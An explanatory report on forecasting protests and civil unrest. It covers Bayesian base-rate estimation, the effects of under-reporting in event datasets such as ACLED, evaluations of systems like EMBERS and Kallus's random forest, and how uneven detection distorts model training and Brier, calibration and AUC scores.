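The prior, meaning the estimate made before seeing the country's own data, therefore has the same effect as observing α events in β months. With α = 2 and β = 0.5, its mean is 4 events a month. Three empty months lower the estimate to (2 + 0) ÷ (0.5 + 3) = 0.57 a month, and 24 empty months lower it to 2 ÷ 24.5 = 0.08. Allowing for uncertainty about the rate, the chance of at least one event next month is about 40 percent after three empty months and 8 percent after 24.

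Three empty months cut the estimate by six sevenths because this prior is weak, equivalent to only half a month of data. If the similar countries have a mean rate M and a variance V between them, then α = M² ÷ V and β = M ÷ V, so the prior here corresponds to a variance of 8. The countries therefore differ widely, and their average predicts any one country's rate poorly. If their rates were all close to four, with a variance of 0.4, then α would be 40 and β would be 10. After three empty months the estimate would be 40 ÷ 13, or 3.1 a month, and after 24 it would still be 1.2.

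Partial pooling is common in epidemiology, where a small area may have few cases. *Bayesian multistate modelling of incomplete chronic disease burden data* (2021) describes earlier work that used data from many areas together to set the prior for each one. Tiwari and colleagues did something similar when weighting different forecasting methods. The smaller a group of questions was, the further they moved its weights towards the overall ones. A group with n resolved questions kept n ÷ (n + 50) of its own estimate, so the weights for a group with 50 questions were halfway between its own estimate and the overall one.

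Some direct evidence supports using partial pooling on under-reported counts. *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses* (2024) held back about 20 percent of its records and predicted them from the rest. Partial pooling did better than treating all the colleges alike or treating each one separately. Protest data may behave differently, but a forecaster can run the same test on past years.

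### When the empty months are missing reports

The estimate of 0.08 assumes that the dataset would have recorded an event if one had happened. If it records each event with detection probability d, then n empty months count as only d × n months of full observation. The estimate becomes α ÷ (β + dn), provided the prior describes all events, not just recorded ones.

| Detection probability | Events a month after 3 empty months | After 24 empty months |
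|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| 43% | 1.12 | 0.18 |
| 15% | 2.11 | 0.49 |
| 0% | 4.00 | 4.00 |

With no coverage, the empty months contain no information and the estimate stays at four. With 15 percent detection, 24 empty months leave an estimate six times as high as with full detection. But a forecast of what the dataset will record has to be multiplied by 15 percent again, which gives 0.07 a month, almost the same as with full detection. After two years of zeros, poor detection therefore makes very little difference to a forecast of ACLED's counts, unless ACLED finds a better source, though it still matters a great deal to an aid agency.

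### Choosing the comparison group

"Similar countries" could mean neighbours, countries with the same kind of government, or countries of the same size and income. The choice of group matters most when the record is short. Suppose one group has a mean of 4 events a month and another has a mean of 0.5, with α = 2 for both. After three empty months, the estimate is 0.57 with the first group and 2 ÷ 7 = 0.29 with the second. After 24 empty months, the estimates are 0.08 and 0.07.

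Countries differ too much for the world average to be a good default. Carnegie's tracker recorded just over 107 significant protests in twelve months, in about 57 countries. If all roughly 195 countries had the same rate and the protests were independent, about 82 would have had at least one. The protests were concentrated in fewer countries, some of which had several.

Neighbours are a reasonable place to start, because Braha found that countries with high unrest tend to be near one another. He points out that this doesn't prove that unrest spread across borders. The pattern is useful to a forecaster either way, since neighbours may also share food prices, a language or a type of government. But their press may be very different. A censored country next to several with free newspapers will get a prior that is too high for recorded protests, even if people there protest just as often.

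Researchers who forecast deaths in armed conflict have tested several comparison groups. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025) describes simple benchmarks from VIEWS, a conflict forecasting project, for small map grid cells. One uses the cell's last 12 months, another adds the same months from the immediately neighbouring cells, and a third draws on the past 240 months. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024) reports that the benchmark that included neighbours considerably outperformed a forecast of zero everywhere. The 240-month benchmark did about as well as the zero forecast, because 99.5 percent of the historical values were zeros. For whole countries, a benchmark that gave every country the same worldwide historical distribution beat the other benchmarks for 2022 on one measure. No comparison group was best every time, and these results are for war deaths, which are much rarer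 than protests.

A practical approach is to pick two or three plausible comparison groups before looking at their rates, then check which would have given the best forecasts in earlier years. If the rates still differ, the range between them is a fair measure of the forecaster's uncertainty. Each group should be similar in population and coverage to the place being forecast, or the forecaster should at least adjust for the differences. A rate from India, for instance, is of little use for Bhutan unless the forecaster divides it by population.

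### What rarity does to alarms

The base rate also affects how likely an alarm is to be correct, which is why precision fell so far when the invented forecaster moved to a calmer region. A hypothetical warning system catches 80 percent of events and raises a false alarm in 10 percent of the country-months without one. Over 1,000 country-months with a base rate of 20 percent, it raises 160 true alarms and 80 false ones, for a precision of 67 percent. At a base rate of 2 percent, it raises 16 true alarms and 98 false ones, and precision falls to 14 percent.

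The calculation is quicker with odds. An alarm from this system multiplies the odds of an event by 8, which is its 80 percent detection rate divided by its 10 percent false-alarm rate. At a base rate of 20 percent, the odds rise from 1 to 4 to 2 to 1, or a probability of 67 percent. At a base rate of 2 percent, they rise from 1 to 49 to 8 to 49, or 14 percent. For half its alarms to be correct at the 2 percent base rate, the system would have to cut its false-alarm rate to about 1.6 percent while still catching 80 percent of events.

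Shortening the window has a similar effect. With two events a year at a constant rate, the base rate is 15 percent for a month and 4 percent for a week. If the system had the same recall and false-alarm rate for both, about 59 percent of its monthly alarms would be right but only about a quarter of its weekly ones.

Onsets are rarer still. Soltani and colleagues report that armed conflict onsets make up only 1 percent of observations in UCDP's data, so a two-year test period might contain none. At that base rate, the warning system above would have a precision of 7 percent. That could be good enough if responding to an alarm means a few phone calls, but not if it means evacuating staff.

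### Colombia and Pakistan

The RAND Forecasting Initiative, a public forecasting project that has since closed, asked two questions that can now be answered from ACLED's counts. One, *How many protests and riots will ACLED record in Colombia?* (2023), covered June 2023 to May 2024 and offered five bands. The count fell in the band from 2,250 to 2,999. The crowd of 47 forecasters gave that band a 97 percent probability in its final forecast.

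The RAND Forecasting Initiative's question *Will ACLED record 9,000 or more protests and riots in Pakistan?* (2023) covered 2023. The final forecast from 56 people put the probability of this at 1 percent, and ACLED's count stayed below 9,000. ACCORD's *Pakistan, Year 2023* (2024), a summary of ACLED data by an Austrian centre that researches countries of origin for asylum cases, lists 6,542 protests and 407 riots, 6,949 in total.

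Both forecasts were right, but they are weak evidence of foresight. The archive defines the final forecast as the last one before the question closed, and both questions closed the day after their windows ended, when ACLED had already published nearly all of the events. If events had occurred at an even pace, the Colombian count would have passed the two lowest bands by the end of January 2024 at the latest, four months before the question closed. In Pakistan, an even pace would have produced about 5,200 events by the end of September. Reaching 9,000 would then have required almost 1,270 a month for the rest of the year, more than twice the usual number.

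Forecasts from the first few weeks, when a base rate would have been most useful, would be a fairer test. For Pakistan, ACCORD's *Pakistan, Jahr 2020* (2021) gives 8,300 protests and riots, and its *Pakistan, Year 2021* (2024) gives 7,068. The threshold of 9,000 was 8 percent above the first total and 27 percent above the second. A constant-rate model based on either year would have put the chance of reaching it at practically zero. But the two totals differ by 1,232, about ten times the typical difference under such a model, so a forecast that close to zero was unjustified. Something like 5 or 10 percent would have been a sensible opening forecast, though the total for 2022 could have changed that.

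The two Pakistani totals also come from ACLED files downloaded three years apart, so later revisions may account for part of the difference. ACCORD leaves out incidents it can't place on the map.

For Colombia, the main uncertainty was whether there would be another burst of protest. Replacing one average month of the 2023–24 count with a month like May 2021 would have raised the total to at least about 2,960, and probably moved the answer into the top band. In May 2023, a forecaster therefore had to estimate both the ordinary monthly rate, from five years of data, and the chance of another national wave within a year, from only a few examples.

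## What forecasting systems have achieved, and in which countries

An unrest forecasting system has to beat a base rate and a persistence forecast, because both take almost no effort to produce. Some systems have done so, but the clearest successes involve unrest that was already under way or that organisers had announced.

### EMBERS in Latin America

EMBERS was an automated system that emailed about 40 forecasts a day to IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services. *'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues, 2014) describes the system's first 15 months, from November 2012. EMBERS covered Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Ecuador, El Salvador, Mexico, Paraguay, Uruguay and Venezuela. Each forecast gave a date, a city, the group that would protest, the reason and a probability.

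Five models generated the alerts:

- One searched news, blogs, tweets and Facebook event pages for announcements, such as a phrase meaning "plan to strike" in the same sentence as a future date.
- One started with a few words like "protest" and kept adding terms that appeared alongside them on Twitter. Muthiah, Butler and colleagues (2016), in *EMBERS at 4 years*, give the example of Venezuela in 2014, where it picked up protests over a shortage of toilet paper.
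- One measured how far a topic spread from user to user on Twitter. Cadena, Korkmaz and colleagues (2015), in *Forecasting Social Unrest Using Activity Cascades*, tested this approach in Brazil, Mexico and Venezuela.
- One was a logistic regression on keyword counts, exchange rates, ICEWS and GDELT events, and the use of Tor, software that hides people's identity online.
- One ignored the news and repeated any combination of place, reason, group and weekday that had occurred at least twice in the previous three months.

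Analysts at MITRE, a research organisation that works for the American government, compiled the record of outcomes from newspapers each month. The EMBERS developers had no part in this, and they sent their forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes. That makes the test more convincing than most, which researchers run on data they already hold.

MITRE paired each alert with at most one event in the same country, no more than seven days from the predicted date. It then scored the alert's quality, giving up to one point each for the date, place, type of event and group. An alert that was three days off on the date but otherwise right would score 3.57 out of 4. Lead time ran from the alert to the newspaper report, not to the protest. An alert sent on Tuesday about a march on Monday could therefore count as a success if the newspaper reported the march on Wednesday.

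In one month across the ten countries, EMBERS had an average quality score of 3.11, a lead time of 8.88 days, precision of 0.69 and recall of 0.82. The precision and recall figures are less informative than they look, because in six countries every event had a matching alert (a recall of 1.0), so precision depended only on how many alerts EMBERS sent. Brazil's precision of 0.45 means that EMBERS sent about 100 alerts for every 45 events, and doesn't show that the system could distinguish weeks with more unrest from calmer ones.

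EMBERS is better judged against a base-rate model, which issued alerts at the rate of the previous three months. EMBERS's quality score was about 0.4 points higher than that model's, or about 1.0 higher when an alert had to be within 300 kilometres of the event. Much of its advantage therefore seems to have come from predicting where protests would happen. None of the five component models had a higher average quality score than the one that only repeated recent history.

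IARPA set targets for the project, and Muthiah and colleagues report how EMBERS did against them in its third year.

| Measure | Target for month 36 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time | 7 days | 9.76 days |
| Quality score | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Probability score (1 minus the Brier score) | 0.85 | 0.88 |

Removing social media data cut recall by a third. Lead time fell by more than half without news and blogs, because organisers often used them to announce protests well in advance.

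Some of the failures seem to have come from problems in processing text. In March 2015, when about a million Brazilians demonstrated against President Dilma Rousseff, EMBERS forecast far too few events. The team had recently replaced the software that reads dates in text, and its Portuguese rules, translated from the Spanish ones, didn't work well enough. In Mexico, EMBERS failed to predict the size of the protests on 1 December 2014, perhaps because it couldn't read the date in the hashtag "#1Dmx".

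By 2016 the team had extended EMBERS to other parts of the world. Later researchers have taken up some of the same ideas. *Planned Event Forecasting using Future Mentions and Related Entity Extraction* (2025), for example, searches Indian news for protest announcements and tries to identify which of the people and organisations in an article are involved in the protest.

### F1 scores from busy and quiet countries

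*Multi-Source Models for Civil Unrest Forecasting* forecast unrest each day in six Latin American countries from November 2012 to August 2014. Its inputs were much the same as those of EMBERS's logistic regression, and it also used an independently compiled outcome record. F1 scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.95. News and social media were more useful than the event databases, though social media made the results more variable.

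A forecaster with no skill can get an F1 of 0.95 if protests are common enough. Predicting a protest in every period gives a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the base rate, p, so the F1 is 2p ÷ (1 + p).

| Share of periods with a protest | F1 from always predicting one |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.95 |
| 52% | 0.68 |
| 20% | 0.33 |
| 5% | 0.10 |

If a model for the quiet country in the last row caught 60 percent of the weeks with protests and raised a false alarm in 5 percent of the others, its F1 would be only 0.47, because protests are rare there and precision would be low. That is still almost five times the score for always predicting a protest. In the busiest country, a model with an F1 of 0.95 may do no better than always predicting a protest. MITRE's record contained hundreds of events a month across ten countries, so some of those countries probably had protests on most days. The differences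 between the six F1 scores may therefore reflect how often people protested as much as how well the models worked.

### Kallus's study of 18 countries

Kallus (2014), in *Predicting Crowd Behavior with Big Public Data*, partly avoided this problem by comparing each country's protest coverage with its own normal level. He used protest mentions that the company Recorded Future had extracted from over 300,000 websites in seven languages. A protest counted as significant if mainstream coverage over three days was at least 2.875 times the country's average, after an adjustment for the growing number of sources. About 6 percent of three-day periods qualified.

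The model was a random forest, which combines the predictions of a large set of decision trees. Its inputs were recent coverage of protests, the violence of the language used, and statements in the news or on Twitter about protests in the coming days. Kallus trained it on data from January 2011 to early March 2013, then tested it on the four months to 10 July. He compared it with a persistence forecast for the next three days.

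| | Random forest | Persistence forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Significant periods caught | 76% | 27% |
| Other periods correctly left without an alarm | 69% | 94% |
| Balanced accuracy (the average of the two) | 72% | 60% |
| Precision, if 6% of periods are significant | 14% | 22% |

The last row follows from the first two. The random forest caught almost three times as many significant periods, but only about one in seven of its alarms would have been correct. A company that told its staff to stay at home after every alarm would have done so about a third of the time.

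Kallus also made forecasts for 37 cities and got a balanced accuracy of 85 percent. In that version he used the same threshold for every city, and Cairo alone accounted for 40 percent of the significant periods in the test. Some of the improvement therefore came from recognising the kind of city that often has big protests.

The newest of these tests, *From Seasonality to Semantics*, forecasts whether a social conflict will block any of six main highways in Bolivia, using news headlines and a model of weekly and yearly patterns. Its data on roadblocks come from the state road authority, so they don't depend on press coverage. Over 1,762 days between August 2021 and June 2026, its next-day forecasts had an AUC of 0.677 and a Brier score of 0.220, compared with 0.247 for the seasonal model alone.

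That is an improvement of 11 percent, but the seasonal model was a weak baseline. Roadblocks occurred on roughly 38 to 41 percent of days, and forecasting that overall rate every day would have produced a Brier score of about 0.24, slightly better than the seasonal model's. The news-based system improved on this constant forecast by only 7 to 9 percent. The gain still matters because the outcome record is unusually good and the test covers almost five years.

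### Forecasts for a whole country and year

In *Forecasting Social Unrest*, Redl and Hlatshwayo (2021) built their year-ahead model at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) using more than 340 indicators for 125 countries from 1996 to 2020. It correctly forecast unrest about two-thirds of the time. Judging that result requires knowing how many false alarms the model raised and how well a persistence forecast, based only on the previous year's unrest, would have done. High existing unrest was one of the model's main predictors, so a persistence forecast would share at least some of its skill.

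The outcomes came from an IMF index that counts sharp spikes in press reports containing certain keywords as unrest. The IMF has continued to update the index, which records past unrest and does not forecast it. Barrett (2024), in *Reported Social Unrest Index*, found that unrest worldwide had been broadly stable since June 2023.

Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari (2022), in *When the Levee Breaks*, forecast armed and unarmed conflict together. They define unarmed conflicts as campaigns of at least a thousand people that last a week or more and seek to change the political system fundamentally, so these are much larger than ordinary protests. Unarmed conflicts occurred in 6 percent of country-years and armed conflicts in 15 percent.

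They trained eight kinds of model, and five combinations of them, on data from 1995 to 2008 and tested them on later years. The inputs were slow-changing conditions, such as population and income, and yearly counts of events from ICEWS. Among models that did not include the previous year's conflict as an input, the best AUC was 0.978 for armed conflict and 0.829 for unarmed conflict. An earlier attempt by Chenoweth and Ulfelder had reached about 0.75 for unarmed conflict, so the newer methods helped. But models of unarmed conflict that also included whether a campaign had been under way the year before still did better.

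The gap between 0.978 and 0.829 is a reason not to judge protest forecasting by the record of conflict forecasting. ACLED's Conflict Alert System (CAST) forecasts organised violence and VIEWS forecasts deaths in armed conflict, so even if both were very accurate, that would not show that anyone can forecast protests.

### Machine Learning for Peace

The Machine Learning for Peace project at the University of Pennsylvania tried to improve forecasts by using more local news. *Tracking Civic Space in Developing Countries* (Moratz, Springman and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of over 120 million articles in 36 languages, more than 95 percent of them from news outlets based in the countries covered. Software sorts the articles into 20 types of event, including protests, arrests and censorship, and measures how much attention each type gets each month. The data now cover 65 countries.

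Soltani and colleagues used data from 64 of these countries in their crisis forecasts. The project also published forecasts of its own event types. According to an MLP update, when its standard models predicted a major event, one followed about 70 percent of the time. This figure measures precision and doesn't show how many major events the models missed. The updates highlighted forecasts only from the more accurate models. A newer set of models forecast rarer "shocks", which the updates mentioned once their estimated chance reached 25 percent.

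The forecasts have since stopped. DevLab's *Civic Space* page says the project lost its forecasting funds in February 2025, after the American government cancelled a defence research programme and dismantled USAID, and dates the last forecast to November 2024. DevLab@Penn's *Semi-Weekly MLP Data Update* (2025), dated 3 January, still included forecasts of major events in Turkey, El Salvador, Malaysia and Pakistan. These were not necessarily protest forecasts, because "major events" could mean any of the project's categories. The team launched three public dashboards in February 2026, but PDRI-DevLab@Penn's *New Dashboards for a Rapidly Changing World* (2026) describes them as tools for following and comparing trends and mentions no new forecasts.

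### Continuing unrest and onset

A forecaster can also have a good AUC and be completely unable to forecast onset. In the invented record of 120 months used earlier, riots occurred in 50 percent of months that followed a riot and 9 percent of months that followed a quiet one. A forecaster who knows only what happened last month gets an AUC of 0.71 across the whole record. But this forecaster gives the same probability to all 102 months that followed a quiet month, so the AUC for those months is 0.5. Anyone testing a system for early warning should score these months separately.

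EMBERS missed the start of the June 2013 protests in Brazil, which were set off by a rise in bus fares and became the largest in the country's recent history, but it forecast their later growth and spread quite well. About 68 percent of its alerts in that period came from the model that looked for announcements. Once a movement exists, people have to tell one another where to meet next, and the model can detect those messages.

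Muthiah and colleagues distinguish between protests by what a forecaster can know about them. Organisers announce planned protests, and recurring protests, such as the weekly gatherings of the mothers of the disappeared in Argentina, happen on a regular day. With spontaneous protests, the grievance may be well known, but nobody knows which incident will bring people out. With "black swan" events, neither the cause nor the timing is known in advance.

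The team did report that EMBERS forecast "surprising" events better than the base-rate model. However, it defined these as events that would not be expected from the previous three months, and the base-rate model used only those three months, so the comparison was bound to favour EMBERS. The list of surprising events also includes the Brazilian protests in both June and July 2013, although they were no longer new by July.

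Kallus's results are more encouraging. The persistence forecast caught only 27 percent of significant periods, so most were new surges, and the random forest must have caught many of these. Still, a surge in coverage is not always the start of unrest after a quiet period. His main example is the wave of protests in Egypt around 30 June 2013, which the model predicted from 6 June. By then, people were already calling for demonstrations on 30 June, the anniversary of President Morsi taking office.

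The Arab Spring was a harder test for Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari's chosen model. Seven countries with enough data had an unarmed campaign in 2011, and the model gave them these probabilities of having one.

| Country | Forecast probability |
|---|---|
| Morocco | 97.5% |
| Egypt | 50.7% |
| Tunisia | 0.3% |
| Bahrain | 0.2% |
| Iran | 0.1% |
| Jordan | 0.1% |
| Syria | 0% |

The model did better at identifying countries at risk of some kind of conflict. It gave seven countries in the region more than a 10 percent chance of a conflict of either kind, and all seven had one. For unarmed campaigns alone, though, its forecasts for the region's 17 countries have a Brier score of about 0.31, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving every country a 50 percent chance. One extraordinary year is not a fair test of a model's average performance, but it is the kind of year people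 want to be warned about.

*A Mixed-Methods Analysis of Repression and Mobilization in Bangladesh's July Revolution* predicted protest activity one day ahead during the uprising, and explained about 65 percent of the variation on days not used to fit the model. The most important predictor was the violent dispersal of protesters, followed by the number of recent events. Both help forecast whether an uprising will grow, but they exist only once people are on the streets.

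### Where researchers have tested these systems

In *Using Social Media To Predict the Future*, Phillips, Dowling and colleagues (2017) found that work on forecasting unrest from social media concentrated on the Middle East and Latin America, with little on Western countries. Researchers had often trained their models on periods of heavy unrest. Across all the subjects in the review, from elections to disease, Phillips and colleagues found that results often failed to generalise.

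Newer reviews don't fully show which countries have been studied. Deng and Ning organise the work mainly by method. The review in *From Seasonality to Semantics* finds that studies favour English-language settings or events that attract international attention. The main tests fit the description of international attention better, since most of them cover countries where English is not the main language. Recent work has added some places, including South Africa (*Forecasting Civil Unrest in South Africa Using Social Media Data*, 2025).

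The table shows where the studies discussed so far have forecast protests over days, weeks or a few months. It leaves out work on language models and Machine Learning for Peace.

| Region | Countries |
|---|---|
| Latin America | The ten EMBERS countries; Bolivia |
| Middle East and North Africa | Bahrain, Egypt, Iran, Jordan, Lebanon, Libya, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Tunisia, Yemen |
| South and South-East Asia | Afghanistan, Bangladesh, India, Indonesia, Nepal, Pakistan, Sri Lanka |
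| Sub-Saharan Africa | Nigeria, South Africa, Sudan |
| Europe | Greece, Italy |

All ten countries in the Middle East and North Africa, and both European ones, come from Kallus's four-month test. Central Asia and French-speaking West Africa do not appear. DevLab@Penn's January 2025 update included forecasts for Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, but Machine Learning for Peace's overall figure of 70 percent doesn't measure how well it predicted protests there. The yearly models cover many more countries, but they can't show whether anyone could have forecast a riot there a week ahead.

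Ramakrishnan and colleagues say they chose Latin America because it had good press coverage, a growing number of people on social media, and many protests every day, which gave the models plenty to learn from. These conditions should also make forecasting relatively easy. The results from Brazil or Mexico are therefore weak evidence of how well a system would work in a country with few protests, a censored press and little public social media.

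### Who uses the forecasts

Analysts in several branches of the American government used EMBERS. Some wanted as many alerts as possible, while others wanted a few reliable ones about a single country. Kallus expected companies to use forecasts to protect staff and supply chains, and the Bolivian system is meant for transport planning. Governments could also use forecasts to stop people from protesting. Paris Peace Forum's *Machine Learning for Peace* (2022) presents that project as helping civil society keep up with governments that can already anticipate and pre-empt citizens' actions. Muthiah and colleagues accept that both democratic and authoritarian governments could abuse such systems, but argue that forecasts may also lead governments to address a grievance before people have to march. Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari consider the danger from their own model remote for now, because it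 doesn't identify causes or suggest how to prevent an uprising. This is reasonable for a yearly forecast about a whole country, but much less so for a system like EMBERS. One of its alerts predicted a violent protest in Caracas on 18 February 2014 and listed the opposition leader Leopoldo López among the "major players", information the police could act on without knowing what causes protests.

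## How uneven records distort training and scoring

Researchers usually train a forecasting model on a record of past unrest and test it on a later part of the same record. If the record misses more events in some places than in others, the model learns the gaps as if they were calm, and the test doesn't reveal the mistake. The problem comes from a simple relation:

recorded rate = true rate × detection probability.

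Suppose two provinces each have ten protests a month, but a dataset records 80 percent of them in the first province and 20 percent in the second. The dataset then contains eight protests a month in the first and two in the second. A model trained on these counts will rate the first province as four times as risky, although both have the same number of protests.

Correcting for the national detection rate doesn't remove the gap between the provinces. The dataset has ten of the country's 20 protests, so national detection is 50 percent, and the correction doubles the provinces' counts from eight and two to 16 and four. The total is now right, but the first province still looks four times as risky as the second.

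The size of the error also depends on the question. The table gives the chance that the dataset will contain a given number of protests next month, assuming protests occur independently at a constant rate.

| Protests in the dataset | Full detection | 80% detection | 20% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 86% |
| At least five | 97% | 90% | 5% |

### What a model learns from the gaps

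Past events are usually the strongest input to a forecast. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* points out that in armed conflict forecasting, the same flawed datasets supply both the most important inputs and the outcome to predict. The inputs and the outcome then share the same errors. If ten protests happen each month but the dataset records about two, a model trained on those records will forecast about two for next month. The forecast will look accurate because the dataset will miss most of next month's protests as well.

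Gaps can also create false onsets. If a province has one riot every month and the dataset records each with a probability of 20 percent, any twelve-month period has about a 7 percent chance of being blank. The next recorded riot would look like the start of unrest after a quiet year. A model would be trained to treat whatever preceded that riot as a warning sign, even though the rate of riots had not changed.

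Conditions that improve reporting can look like causes of unrest. If mobile phones raise the share of protests that are recorded from 20 to 80 percent but have no effect on protests themselves, a model will associate phones with four times as much unrest. The apparent effect can also have the wrong sign. A reform that halves the number of protests but triples the share recorded will seem to increase protests by 50 percent.

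In the dispute over phones and violence in Africa, Hollenbach and Pierskalla ran simulations that allowed for some missing events. According to Razakason and colleagues, the link between phones and violence held even when the simulations assumed that up to 25 percent of events in areas without phone coverage were missing. But if records were complete in areas with coverage, missing 25 percent of events elsewhere would inflate the ratio of events between the two by only a third. Datasets often miss a much larger share of protests.

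Some evidence suggests that incomplete records change research findings. Shaver and colleagues describe an earlier exercise in which they reran the analyses from published economics and political science articles, replacing high-quality administrative data with data from the media. They could not recover most of the results. Some results may have disappeared simply because there were fewer events to analyse. The articles also tried to explain events rather than forecast them, but a forecasting model gets its weights from the same kinds of association.

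Well-recorded places also have more influence on the fitted model. Suppose two provinces each have riots in 30 months out of 100, but the dataset captures 80 percent of those months in the first province and 20 percent in the second. The dataset then contains 24 riot months for the first and six for the second. A model that predicted all 24 and none of the six would have a measured recall of 80 percent. If riots followed fuel price rises in the first province and evictions in the second, a model trained on both would put most of the weight on fuel prices.

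Beieler raised this problem in *Prediction and Data Availability* at the end of 2013, during mass killings in the Central African Republic and South Sudan. He found that GDELT had very little data on either country compared with Kenya or especially Egypt. He worried less about algorithms than about data, which was often poorest for the countries people most wanted forecasts for.

Finally, adding a source can look like an outbreak of unrest in the data. If the source raises detection from 20 to 40 percent, the recorded count in a province with ten protests a month rises from two to four, and a model built to detect escalation raises an alarm. The count then stays at four for as long as the source lasts, so the alarm appears correct.

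FiveThirtyEight's article on Nigerian kidnappings presented a rising number of GDELT entries as an acceleration in kidnappings, and also put events in the wrong place. OpenNews quotes the social scientist Erin Simpson, who explained that GDELT's 649 "kidnappings" in four months were 649 news stories, and that any trend in GDELT has to allow for the rapid growth in the number of stories. In a correction reprinted in Salon's *FiveThirtyEight issues brutally honest correction* (2014), FiveThirtyEight accepted that the article should have referred only to media reports of kidnappings.

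### A simulation with crime reports

Most of these effects follow from arithmetic, but the arithmetic doesn't show how large they are in a working model. To measure their size, researchers need to know the true number of events, which they do if they simulate the events themselves. The closest example of such a simulation concerns crime.

In *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) simulated six years of crime in Bogotá. A survey of about 10,000 residents supplied the rates of victimisation and reporting in each of 19 districts. Between 13 and 33 percent of victims had reported the crime to the police, depending on the district. The researchers trained one self-exciting model, like the Hawkes process described earlier, on all the simulated crimes and another on only the reported ones. Each day for 189 days,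 each model selected the 50 one-kilometre squares with the highest predicted crime.

The model trained on all crimes picked about the right number of squares in every district. In Usaquén, which had the city's highest victimisation rate and its lowest reporting rate (13 percent), the other model picked only 20.4 percent of the right number. In Kennedy, where 28 percent of victims reported the crime, it picked 126.1 percent of the right number. On average, the least crime-ridden square it picked in Rafael Uribe Uribe had 2.7 times as much true crime as the equivalent square in Kennedy. A simple moving average had similar errors, so the choice of model didn't cause them.

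Akpinar and colleagues then divided each forecast by the district's reporting rate. This brought the number of squares in most districts closer to the truth, but they were often the wrong squares. A single rate per district can't show where in the district the missing crimes were. The national correction in the two-province example fails for the same reason.

This was a favourable test for the correction because the researchers knew the reporting rates exactly and the model had nearly the same form as the process that generated the crimes. Protest forecasters have neither advantage. Protest coverage can also be more uneven than crime reporting. The highest reporting rate in Bogotá was about two and a half times the lowest, while the coverage of Dollbaum's activist dataset was about four times as high in Perm as in Tyumen.

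A simulation can also leave out uneven reporting by assumption. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which used crime data from Baltimore, applied the same reporting probability to every neighbourhood and lists this as a limitation. Uniform under-reporting lowers every count by the same proportion, so only chance changes how the neighbourhoods rank.

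### When the distortion is harmless

When ACLED's count will settle a forecast, uneven detection is part of the outcome, and a model that learns it has learned something useful.

Uneven coverage also matters little if detection is constant and the forecaster cares only about change within one place. When protests in the poorly recorded province double from 10 to 20, the recorded count also doubles, from 2 to 4. Dividing each province's count by its own past average removes the difference in detection. ForecastBench's questions about whether a country will exceed its recent average work in much the same way.

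Small counts are noisier. With an average of two recorded protests a month, chance alone will produce at least double the average in about 14 percent of months. With an average of eight, that happens in under 1 percent of months. A model that reacts to every doubling will therefore raise many more false alarms in provinces with fewer recorded protests.

Miller and colleagues argue that random omissions may have little influence on research, whereas systematic ones are a lasting source of bias. That is reasonable for comparisons between places, but even random omissions make the forecast probability of an event too low.

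Constant detection is the harder condition to meet, because unrest itself can change detection. Hellmeier and colleagues found that reporters pay more attention to a country after a prominent protest. Shaver and colleagues note that governments in many countries with unrest or political violence also shut down the internet or phone networks, and that blackouts probably restricted reporting after the 2022 protests in Iran. If protests double from ten one month to 20 the next while a blackout halves detection from 40 to 20 percent, the dataset has four protests in both months, and the increase is missing from the model's data.

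### How the test shares the fault

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is the average of

(p − y)²

over all forecasts, where p is the forecast probability and y is the outcome. In practice, y is 1 if the dataset contains the event and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose the true chance of a riot in a given month is 0.30, and the dataset captures 30 percent of the months that have one. The dataset will then show a riot in 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09 of months. A forecaster who always answers 0.30, the true chance, has an expected score of 0.09 × 0.70² + 0.91 × 0.30², or 0.126, which is worse than the score of a forecaster who always answers 0.09.

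| Forecast | Expected score against what happened | Expected score against the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.210 | 0.126 |
| 0.09 | 0.254 | 0.082 |

The ranking reverses, so a team that chose between the two by test score would discard the one that was right about riots. More data wouldn't help, because the expected score for a constant forecast p is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where q is the share of months with events in the dataset. This is always lowest when p equals q, since the score is designed to reward the best probability for the outcome used in scoring.

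Calibration has the same weakness. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as its probabilities imply, so that events given a 30 percent chance happen about 30 percent of the time. A forecaster who always gives riots a 9 percent chance is perfectly calibrated against the dataset, even though riots actually happen more than three times as often.

Forecasts can also look well calibrated overall but be poorly calibrated in every province. In the two provinces with 24 and six recorded riot months, a forecast of 15 percent for both matches the combined record of 30 in 200. But it is below the first province's recorded rate, above the second's, and half the true rate in both. A 2022 review of armed conflict forecasting by the UN's OCHA Centre for Humanitarian Data found that models giving a probability of conflict lacked validation of their calibration.

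A model can score above chance on AUC just by assigning higher probabilities where press coverage is better. Suppose a model gives the first province, which has better coverage, a higher probability of a riot every month. Both provinces have riots equally often, so the model's AUC is 0.5 against the riots that actually occurred, the same as guessing, but 0.68 against the dataset.

Measured precision falls too, because a correct alarm counts as false if the riot never enters the dataset. If two thirds of a system's alarms are right in both provinces, its measured precision will be 53 percent in the first and 13 percent in the second. Measured recall, by contrast, stays accurate as long as the dataset is equally likely to include riots that followed an alarm and riots that didn't.

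High accuracy figures for coding software don't rule out these distortions. *Measurement of event data from text* (2025) describes how researchers test such software against the "ground truth", meaning the events described in the news report. A program could score perfectly on this test and still produce a dataset containing only one in five of the protests that took place, because protests that no outlet covered don't count as errors.

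### Correcting the score

Weather forecasters have a similar problem because their measurements contain errors. *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models* (Naveau and Bessac, 2018) builds on work by Ferro to develop scoring methods that allow for these errors. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) applies Ferro's method to two weather records that disagree. It scores the forecasts against each record while treating the other as the truth, which gives a cautious estimate when it is unclear which record is better.

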